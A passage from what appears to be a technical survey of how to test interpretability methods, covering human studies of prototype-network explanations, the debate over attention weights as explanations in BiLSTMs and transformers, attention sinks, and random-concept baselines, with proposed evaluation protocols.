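The paper's summary figure for the four-way task is 40%, close to the average over all its tests, which include heatmaps for everyday objects and for photographs that the model got wrong. Participants scored well above that with ProtoPNet, at 54.5%, although Kim and colleagues did not run this task on the prototype networks' mistakes. With ProtoTree they scored 33.8%, only a little better than guessing, even though they had to make just the last two decisions in the tree. They probably didn't score low because they misunderstood the format, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the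 questions about a simple practice tree.

Participants also rated how alike each prototype and its matched region looked, which is the most direct test of whether the model's similarity scores agree with human judgment. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship.

ProtoPNet's result is harder to interpret. Its scores are not on a common scale across images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation. It was −0.25 in one study (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12), neither statistically significant. The negative signs probably mean that people tended to find high-scoring pairs more alike. Kim and colleagues report "no significant negative correlation" as evidence of a gap between the model's scores and human judgment, which makes sense only if agreement would have produced a negative number. It would if the best match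 had rank 1 and the worst had rank 10, but the paper's main text doesn't explain the convention.

The p-values fit this reading because they are what a standard test gives for ten data points, and a ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.6 would not reach significance, so the ProtoPNet result is compatible with both no agreement and fairly strong agreement.

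At the end of each study, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer ranged from 6.2 points for low-risk uses to 10.9 for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet is at most 3.5 points less accurate on birds than models without explanations, so by their own standard these participants would choose it, even though its explanations often didn't help them notice a mistake.

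### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to the design of these studies. They point out that people disagree about what the points on a rating scale mean. ProtoPNet's boxes can also mislead, because a box may include part of the bird when the network responded only to the background around it. Kim and colleagues also left out the scores the network uses to reach its decision.

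Davoodi and colleagues outlined the image region that activated each prototype. They asked participants who had passed a qualification test to choose between examples instead of rating them. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They also tested ACE, a method that finds recurring image patches using an ordinary classifier.

The study tested whether a prototype shows an identifying part of the animal or car, and whether the matched region in a new image shows the same thing. It also tested whether a person can tell from the ten strongest prototypes which class the model predicted.

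| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Model's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not applicable |

Participants accepted fewer than half of each method's matches, even though Davoodi and colleagues chose the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction. Participants accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes considered alone but only 43% of its matches, so a gallery of prototypes is poor evidence of good matches. Most of the later networks also did worse than the original, ProtoPNet. When participants chose the better of two matches from different methods, only TesNet beat ProtoPNet overall.

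Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier only needs a patch to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, not close in absolute terms. In an extreme case, they trained TesNet to separate the seven animal classes with one prototype per class. It reached about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

ProtoPNet's 96% in the last column confirms that people can follow how the model adds up its evidence, which the architecture already guarantees. Participants could have done well on that task without looking at the pictures, because each prototype came with a class number and a relative score, and they could pick the number that appeared most often near the top. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, which was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's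 decisions on birds.

The 40% figure has weaknesses too. Participants judged two matches side by side and could choose one, both or none, so a fair match may have looked poor next to a good one. ProtoPNet's acceptance rate ranged from 31% to 49% depending on which method appeared beside it.

The study also has no matched baseline. ACE comes closest because it works with an ordinary classifier, and ProtoPNet's rate is about 10 points higher. But each ACE pair consisted of two patches from the same group, while each ProtoPNet pair consisted of a prototype and a region of a new image, so part of the difference may come from how Davoodi and colleagues formed the pairs.

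### Recognising birds by car parts

If accuracy doesn't require visible resemblance, a network should be able to classify accurately with prototypes that make no sense. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, built such a network. They trained ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone, on the bird photographs as usual. They then replaced each stored prototype with the most similar latent vector from any part of a car photograph. Finally, they retrained the weights that turn similarity scores into species predictions.

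With the best backbone, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. It fell from 86.1% to 83.6% with a second backbone and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. One of these networks identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by the similarity (3.23 out of 4) between its eye and a car headlight.

A likely reason is that a patch's similarities to 2,000 fixed vectors determine where it lies in latent space, whatever the vectors depict, much as distances to enough landmarks determine a position on a map. Training the final weights can then link those positions to species.

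Baniecki and Biecek see the result as proof of an inherent flaw in prototype networks. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they installed the car parts on purpose, and prototypes from bird photographs may still resemble what they match. It does show that accuracy isn't evidence of resemblance, so reporting that a prototype network is as accurate as an ordinary one doesn't show that its explanations make sense.

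### Repairs, and whether people checked them

One response is to tell users what each prototype responds to. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, slightly changed a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measured how far a prototype's score fell. If a blue bird still matches after its colour shifts to purple, hue has little effect on that prototype's score. They averaged these drops over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched well, to get five importance scores per prototype.

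The scores can correct a natural misreading of what a prototype detects. One prototype shows a red eye, but its hue score is low, and its closest matches from other species show that it responds to light and dark stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matches a patch of a different colour because both are dotted.

Nauta and colleagues did not test this with people, reasoning that they were explaining the model's perception, not human perception. This justifies not asking people which features matter to the model. But they also claim that the importance scores help users reproduce the model's decisions, and a study could test that by asking people to predict similarity scores with and without the importance scores. Their statistical check is no substitute for such a study. They report no significant difference between importance scores from training and test photographs,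 but their p-values are so small that they would normally indicate a difference.

Another response is to train the network to resist the changes that break its explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues added deliberately perturbed photographs to the training set, which cut the success rate of their head-on-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34% for one backbone and from 93% to 27% for the other. But accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points for both backbones, to 56% and 59%.

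The JPEG problem was easier to fix. When the researchers compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, regardless of species, accuracy was 75 to 78% with or without compression in the test set. Similarity scores in their example photographs also became steadier, though not fully stable. No participants judged the matches after either repair.

Automatic scores are a faster check than human studies. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) assembled 22 of them and applied them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, whose prototypes can serve several classes. To test stability, they change an image's brightness, colour, sharpness and compression together and record how much each prototype's score, rank and location change. To test consistency, they use labelled body parts to check whether a prototype highlights the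 same part in different photographs. They also add noise outside the highlighted region, which should barely change the prototype's score if the region covers everything relevant.

These scores can reveal a bad prototype, but they can't show that a match looks right to a person. A prototype that always lands on the head counts as consistent even if the heads look nothing alike. The stability test compresses images to 90% quality, much milder than the 20% in Hoffmann and colleagues' test, so a network could pass it and fail theirs. Another reason for caution is that Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between automatic scores of Grad-CAM heatmap quality and participants' confidence in the predictions.

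In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) have users help repair prototypes. PIP-Net explains each prototype with the ten image patches that activate it most, but these sometimes mix unrelated things, such as heads and wings. A user sorts some of the patches into two groups. The software then duplicates the prototype and trains each copy to respond to one group, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

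They tested this with users on photographs of birds, cars and pets, and report that it made prototypes more consistent without lowering accuracy. This is the only repair described here that its designers checked with people. The same users confirmed that a prototype was mixed, sorted its patches and judged the result, so they may have judged their own work leniently. The users also judged whether a prototype's examples belong together, not whether a new match resembles them.

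Some recent papers again use accuracy as their main evidence. In *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), each class gets five fixed directions in latent space, at right angles to one another, and the backbone learns to align image regions with them. The prototypes are no longer patches of training photographs, so the explanation shows regions of other images that activate the same direction. With one common backbone, OPAL was more accurate than the ordinary network on all five datasets, with 85.6% against 84.2% on birds.

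Carretero and colleagues describe OPAL's explanations as semantically meaningful. They support this with example images and with automatic consistency and stability scores on the bird photographs, where OPAL came second among prototype networks. Neither the images nor the scores show whether people would accept a larger share of OPAL's matches than the 40% they accepted from ProtoPNet.

### A protocol for a similarity test

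The studies above suggest how to test a new prototype network. Researchers can run the main test online with non-experts, because participants only have to judge whether two marked regions look alike.

1. Before collecting any data, write down the claim and the result that would refute it. An example is "people accept the network's strongest matches at least 20 points more often than matches from an ordinary network".

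2. Draw test images at random, and include some that the network gets wrong. For each image, take the prototypes that added most to the winning total, and check that they are enough to reproduce the prediction. Add some low-scoring pairs as well, because a set of uniformly high scores can't show whether people's judgments rise and fall with the score.

3. Build the comparison pairs. For the matched baseline, train an ordinary network with the same backbone on the same images, and pair each test patch with the nearest training patch of the predicted class in that network's latent space. Random pairs of patches from the same class show how much resemblance comes for free. Pairs that other people have already called alike show the highest acceptance rate one can expect.

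4. Outline the region that responded, since a box can take in too much. Add noise outside the outline and report how often the score changes, because a participant can't judge a match fairly if the outline leaves out what the network used. Hide the score, the class and whether the prediction was right.

5. Show one pair at a time and ask whether the two regions show the same thing. Then ask what they share, such as colour, shape or texture, and compare the answers with importance scores like those of Nauta and colleagues. This can reveal a match that people accept for the wrong reason. Give each pair to several people and report how often they agree with one another.

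6. Plan for enough pairs. To have an 80% chance of telling an acceptance rate of 40% from one of 30%, a study needs about 350 independent pairs for each network. For the correlation between scores and judgments, rank the pairs within each image and average over many images, since ten data points settle nothing.

7. Test the other direction of the match too. Compress, brighten or blur a random set of test images, confirm that people still see the same thing in the marked regions, and report how often a top prototype's score falls by more than an amount fixed in advance. Report deliberate attacks separately, as a worst case.

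## How to test attention weights as explanations

Attention weights, like ProtoPNet's similarity scores, are used to compute every prediction and are easy to read. But the prediction may not have depended on the words with the highest weights, even though a heatmap that shades each word by its weight often looks convincing.

Researchers developed the main tests in 2019 and 2020 on recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. The tests carry over to transformers better than the results do.

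### Why each position already holds its neighbours

Jain and Wallace mostly studied a BiLSTM, a bidirectional long short-term memory network. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. A BiLSTM uses one LSTM to read forwards and another to read backwards, then joins their summaries at each position t into a vector hₜ. In a film review, the vectors at "waste" and "was" therefore each depend on every word in the review.

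Attention comes after this step. The model computes the weights αₜ from these vectors and uses them to average the vectors. A final layer, with parameters W and b, turns the average into a prediction. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that the order of these two steps makes no difference:

W(Σ αₜhₜ) + b = Σ αₜ(Whₜ + b)

The term Whₜ + b is the output the model would give if position t had all the attention weight. The actual output is a weighted average of these single-position outputs, so the weights affect it only to the extent that the single-position outputs differ.

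Suppose a text has two positions. The table shows the output for two opposite sets of weights.

| Single-position outputs | Weights (0.9, 0.1) | Weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

One heatmap would highlight the first word and the other the second. In the top row, the positions hold nearly the same value, so the output is almost the same for these opposite heatmaps.

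Trained LSTMs are often closer to the top row. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the position vectors are by averaging each vector's cosine similarity to their mean. A value of 1 means all the vectors point the same way. The LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, while vectors with random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30. On AG News, a set of news articles, Tutek and Šnajder found that a single position gave an average probability of 0.89 when the model's prediction was correct. A position with no evidence of its own would give 0.5.

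They think this happens because training rewards only the correct label. Nothing encourages the network to keep each position's vector close to the word at that position.

### Opposite heatmaps, same prediction

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention agrees with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how much the output responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was how much the output changed when they deleted the word.

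They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, tau between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for the BiLSTM, so the rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs. It was 0.69 for an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before attention averages the results. On posts about baseball and hockey, tau was about 0.1 for the BiLSTM and 0.65 for the averaging encoder.

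Tau counts unimportant words as heavily as important ones. An average SST sentence has 19 words and therefore 171 pairs. If only three words matter, 120 of those pairs consist of two words that don't matter, and their order may be close to random. Two rankings that agreed perfectly about the three important words would then have a tau of only about 0.3. For this reason, Mohankumar and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation, in which large values count for more. For an LSTM, Pearson's correlation was 0.71 on SST, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 for recognising paraphrases.

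Jain and Wallace accept that noise may lower tau, but reply that it should then also have lowered tau for the averaging encoder and for gradients compared with deletion. Tau was usually much higher in both cases. The difference between encoders is therefore better evidence than the tau of 0.4 alone.

Their second experiment kept the position vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In one negative review, the BiLSTM put much of its attention weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006. Across the datasets, many predictions hardly changed even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

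They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing each prediction by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the negative review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability stayed at 0.01.

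Hospital notes about patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights greatly changed the predictions for these notes, and the search rarely found very different weights that left the predictions unchanged. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify diabetes with high precision, so the model has to attend to them. Notes about patients without diabetes have no such words, and their weights could change with little effect on the predictions. The same model's attention weights can therefore be informative for one class and nearly meaningless for the other.

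### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results as convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but the search set the weights independently of those parameters. It also chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one trained model would produce them all. Jain and Wallace had already noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

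*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, and the model must have been trained to handle them. Swapping attention weights fails this condition, and so does deleting words from the input of a model trained only on whole sentences. The definition would therefore also disqualify much of the evidence in favour of attention.

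Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they retrained each BiLSTM with equal attention weights on all positions to find out whether the task needs attention. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
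| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They concluded that attention cannot explain much when a model does as well without it, so they dropped the last two datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

But a trained model can rely on its weights even if the task doesn't require them, so testing for this means changing the weights after training. Retraining with equal weights only tests whether the task requires them. When Tutek and Šnajder made the weights equal after training a similar BiLSTM, its F1 on the baseball and hockey posts fell by 9.8 points, compared with 0.8 in the table. On Diabetes, every change they made to the trained weights reduced F1 to 0, while a model trained with equal weights still reached 0.706.

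The next test measured how much attention weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points, or seeds. On SST, the weights were similar across seeds. On notes about patients without diabetes, they already varied widely, which makes the very different weights the search found for those notes less surprising. This variation also makes the original heatmaps less convincing as explanations, because the words they highlight depend partly on the seed. Still, each seed produces a different model, and different models can make their predictions in different ways.

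In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured whether the weights are useful to a simpler model that reads each word on its own. They gave this model fixed weights during training and testing, including weights from adversaries, which are models trained to attend to different words. The table again gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
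| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the difference on SST was small. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anaemia, partly to the adversary's weights staying closer to the original ones on that task.

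These results are good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary, but they don't show that the BiLSTM used the highlighted words in the same way as the simpler model. Its weights are also computed from vectors that contain information from the whole text, so they may pass on context that the simpler model could not get by itself. Soft concept scores can carry hidden information in a similar way.

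The last test was to train the adversaries as whole models. Each adversary used one set of parameters for all texts and had to match the original model's predictions while its attention weights diverged from the original's. On IMDb, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.615 still had an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, F1 stayed at 0.775 up to a divergence of about 0.41, then fell to 0.690 at 0.65.

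Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but less easily than the text-by-text search had suggested. On IMDb, they found that a coherent model can make nearly the same predictions as the original with very different heatmaps, which supports Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title implies. Tutek and Šnajder add that the test may underestimate how easily attention can be manipulated, because the adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention.

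### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected on principle that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They regard attention as offering an explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding a second set of weights that gives the same prediction does not make the first set false.

Different attention heatmaps can each explain the same prediction when a text contains repeated evidence. Suppose a review includes both "dreadful" and "boring", and either word alone is enough for the model to predict a negative review. A heatmap that highlights only one of these words still gives a sufficient reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several explanations, but they would want the model to highlight all of them.

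The defence doesn't apply when attention moves from "waste" to "was", because "was" is not a second reason to think that a film is bad. More likely, attention to "was" can produce the prediction because the word's vector holds information from the rest of the review.

Putting all the attention weight on one position at a time can distinguish repeated evidence from mixed vectors. Swapping weights can't, because the prediction stays the same in both cases. If the evidence is repeated, "dreadful" and "boring" each give a negative prediction, while "the" gives no clear prediction. If the vectors are mixed, "the" gives a negative prediction too. Tutek and Šnajder plotted these single-position predictions for an SST sentence, and most words gave nearly the same probability as the full model.

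Whether it matters that the attention weights are unique depends on the claim being made. The claim that certain words were enough for the prediction can be true of several sets of words at once. A stronger claim is that the prediction would have changed if the weight had gone elsewhere. If even one very different set of weights gives the same prediction, the stronger claim is false for that text. Many readers of heatmaps assume the stronger claim.

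Wiegreffe and Pinter also note that people who want only a plausible explanation don't need it to be unique. But plausibility has to be tested with people, and neither paper did that.

### Erasing the most heavily weighted positions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They tested only whether attention ranks the position vectors by their effect on the decision, not whether it explains the role of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one, because otherwise the average vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

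Their main models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, using attention over sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random sentence. This supports using attention as an explanation, but the effect was often tiny. In 86 to 91% of documents, depending on the dataset, erasing the top sentence didn't change the decision, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Repeated evidence probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may reveal the topic.

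Serrano and Smith allowed for repeated evidence by erasing positions from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared attention with a random order and with a ranking by gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight affects the decision. Attention usually needed fewer erasures than the random order. But in every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

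The encoder made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder, which had read the whole text, the decision often didn't change until a large fraction of the positions had been removed. It changed sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its closest neighbours. With no encoder it changed much sooner, and attention ranked positions about as well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder and supports the view that mixing before the attention layer causes much of the problem.

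The type of task may matter as well. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures when the input was a pair of texts, but not when it was a single text. Similarly, Mohankumar and colleagues found that when models answered questions about a passage, attention often fell on the answer itself, and erasing those positions quickly changed the model's answer. But Jain and Wallace measured a tau of only 0.20 for questions about news articles, so having two texts doesn't guarantee agreement.

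### Training that makes the weights matter

If mixed vectors are the cause, keeping the vectors apart should make attention more informative. Mohankumar and colleagues added a penalty for position vectors that point the same way. On SST, the vectors' similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%. Shuffling the weights significantly changed the new model's output on several datasets where it had hardly affected the ordinary LSTM.

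Punctuation made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention. In the new model, it received 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared attention heatmaps from the two models and preferred the new model's on 72% of the Yelp reviews and 62% of the sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. Accuracy fell more on questions about news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

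Tutek and Šnajder instead penalised the distance between each position's vector and the input vector of its own word. On AG News, the penalty lowered F1 from 95.9% to 95.0%. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 by 14.6 points, compared with 3.9 without the penalty, and the average single-position probability dropped from 0.89 to 0.62. A larger loss after shuffling shows only that the output depends on where the weight falls. Tutek and Šnajder therefore also estimated how much information each position's vector shares with its own word, which roughly doubled with the penalty.

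In both studies, the baseline was the same kind of network without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the improvement. Tutek and Šnajder still warn that the method is not foolproof, and that one bad explanation could cause harm if people base decisions on it.

### Attention in transformer language models

A BiLSTM classifier of this kind has one attention layer and produces one heatmap. A transformer has many attention layers, each with several heads, and each head computes its own weights for every token. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 126 layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads. A single heatmap for such a model shows either one chosen head or an average over many.

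Mixing also builds up from layer to layer. After the first attention layer, a token's vector already contains information from earlier tokens, and later heads attend to these mixed vectors. A preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder suggests that extra layers can make the trained attention weights matter less, although it used LSTMs. On AG News, replacing the trained attention weights with equal ones lowered F1 by 2.3 points with one LSTM layer but did not lower it with three.

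A further complication in transformers is that many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker that only signals the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 46% in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 78% in the model with 405 billion. They also describe the 78% as a share of attention, but it is a share of heads. At least 62% of all attention weight in the larger model (0.78 × 0.8) therefore went to a token that carries no information about the text.

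A token with a large attention weight may not have a large effect. A head averages value vectors, which it computes from the tokens' vectors, so the size of a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was typically 5 to 30% as long as an ordinary token's. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a start marker whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a word whose value vector has length 1. The marker contributes 0.08 and the word 0.20, so the word contributes two and a half times as much despite having a quarter of the weight.

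Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks let a head stay nearly inactive when it isn't needed, which limits how much tokens mix. One head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. This head's weights are easy to interpret once a researcher knows that weight on the marker means "off".

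Sinks can also make an erasure test misleading. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place. Removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so an erasure test would rank it among the most important tokens in the input. But the model depends on the marker as a place to put unused weight, so the marker's importance doesn't explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

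Researchers disagree about whether sinks are otherwise inert. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some sinks have long value vectors and can dominate a head's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that even sinks with short value vectors matter, because they shift the output slightly and in a similar way at every token. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on both sides, including a claim that sinks carry global information that shapes the model's output. On any of these accounts, the attention weight alone doesn't measure importance.

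### Do the highlighted words beat random ones?

The most direct recent test of attention heatmaps in language models comes from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most weight, and removed the rest. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

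retained share = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (full score − score with empty input)

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" it gives 0.72, and with no text it gives 0.50. The retained share is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%.

That figure means little without a comparison, so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the highlighted tokens beat, so a heatmap no better than random selection would score about 50%.

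They removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts. The table shows both win rates for four of the models, with deletion first.

| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Logical inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
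| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |

Across all seven models and four tasks, the average win rate was 64% with deletion and 62% with replacement. Attention therefore carries some information about which words matter, but the amount varies widely by model and task. The highlighted words beat almost every random set for Qwen on long reviews but did no better than chance for Llama 3.1 on news topics.

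Deleting words and replacing them can give opposite results. Llama 3.2's attention looks excellent on logical inference when words are deleted but worse than random when they are replaced. Neither method is clearly right, since deletion leaves broken sentences and replacement can introduce words that point to another answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty. Prompt wording also matters. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the win rate fell from 72.7% to 43.4% when a minimal prompt replaced the standard one.

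The same experiment casts doubt on gradients as a standard for judging attention. With deletion, attention did worse than random in 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, and gradients did in 14. Gradients often ranked an opening word such as "a" as most important. A low correlation with gradients would therefore be weak evidence against attention in these models. Jain and Wallace had already cautioned against treating gradients as the truth.

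Basu and Chakraborty also compared the highlighted words with words that people had marked as reasons. In three models, the overlap was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04). So a heatmap that matched the human reasons was no more likely to show which words the model's prediction depended on.

These results apply to attention averaged over all heads, which is one common way of using it. The average includes many heads that may be doing almost nothing, and it ignores the lengths of the value vectors. A single well-chosen head might do better, as the apostrophe head suggests, but a researcher would have to show this for each head.

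### Which test answers which question

The two sides of the 2019 debate are compatible because their experiments addressed several questions, although the paper titles suggest a single yes-or-no question. Jain and Wallace showed that in most of their recurrent models, a heatmap is not enough to conclude that the highlighted words produced the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can still contain information about which words are useful, and that some datasets were poorly suited to testing for it.

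| Question | Test | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need attention? | Train again with equal weights | Whether an existing model relies on its weights |
| Does this model's prediction depend on where the weight falls? | Shuffle the weights after training | Whether an unchanged prediction reflects repeated evidence or mixed vectors |
| Does a position hold evidence of its own? | Put all the weight on one position at a time | Which words the evidence came from |
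| Do the weights rank positions by their effect? | Erase positions from the top down, and compare with other rankings | Whether a position's vector represents its word |
| Are the highlighted words enough for the prediction? | Keep them, remove the rest, and compare with random sets | Whether other words would also be enough |
| Do the weights vary by chance? | Train with several seeds | Whether stable weights are faithful |
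| Do the weights pick out useful words? | Impose them on a model that reads each word alone | How the original model used those words |
| Could a model hide its reasons? | Train an adversary | Whether the model in use does so |

For a transformer, the test that keeps the highlighted words is the best starting point, because it changes the text and so avoids the problem of mixed vectors. Researchers should run it with at least two methods of removal and with the prompt that people will use. A claim about a particular head needs a separate test, in which researchers should multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, set the sink aside, and check whether changing that head's output changes the prediction.

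## How to choose comparisons that could make a gain disappear

In Basu and Chakraborty's attention test, a retained share of 79% meant little without the results for random words. Other interpretability scores need similar comparisons, and the choice of comparison determines what the result can show.

In an invented example, an image classifier with ten equally common classes makes its predictions from scores for named concepts, such as "red bill". It gets 75% of test images right, where guessing would get 10%, so the concepts seem to add 65 points. A researcher then replaces every concept with random words, such as "gravel Tuesday", retrains the classifier and gets 73%. The meaning of the words therefore accounts for only 2 of the 65 points. The other 63 come from what the two classifiers share, including the network that processes the images and the layer that learns to combine the scores.

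Even the 2-point difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is also about 2 points with 1,000 test images for each classifier. Repeating the test with many random word lists would show how much the 73% varies.

Because the gap is small, the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that the concept scores are right. The "red bill" score may still track red bills well, but the researcher has to check the scores against labelled images to find out.

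| Comparison | What it takes away | What it means if the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Random words or labels | The meaning of the concepts | The result did not depend on what the concepts mean |
| An untrained network | Everything the network learned | The explanation reflects the data or the architecture |
| A random dictionary | The features an autoencoder learned | A large set of arbitrary features scores as well |
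| A simple method on the same task | The more elaborate method | The task did not need the elaborate method |
| An ordinary model of equal accuracy | The change of design | The redesigned model is no easier to read than an ordinary one of the same ability |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, take the idea of comparing a trained network with a random one from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In that paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues computed saliency maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. They also retrained the network on shuffled labels. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they could not have explained what the network had learned.

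### Random words as concepts

Many newer concept models avoid the cost of annotation by using a language model to list concepts. They often score the concepts with CLIP, a network trained to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. The score for "red bill" is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for those words.

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared concepts from GPT-3 with strings of one to five random English words. On photographs of 200 bird species, 512 random strings worked as well as GPT-3's concepts. Accuracy was still close with 256 random strings but fell sharply with 64. The paper also tested random colours followed by "wings", which at least describe birds. These did better than random words when the list was short and worse when it was long.

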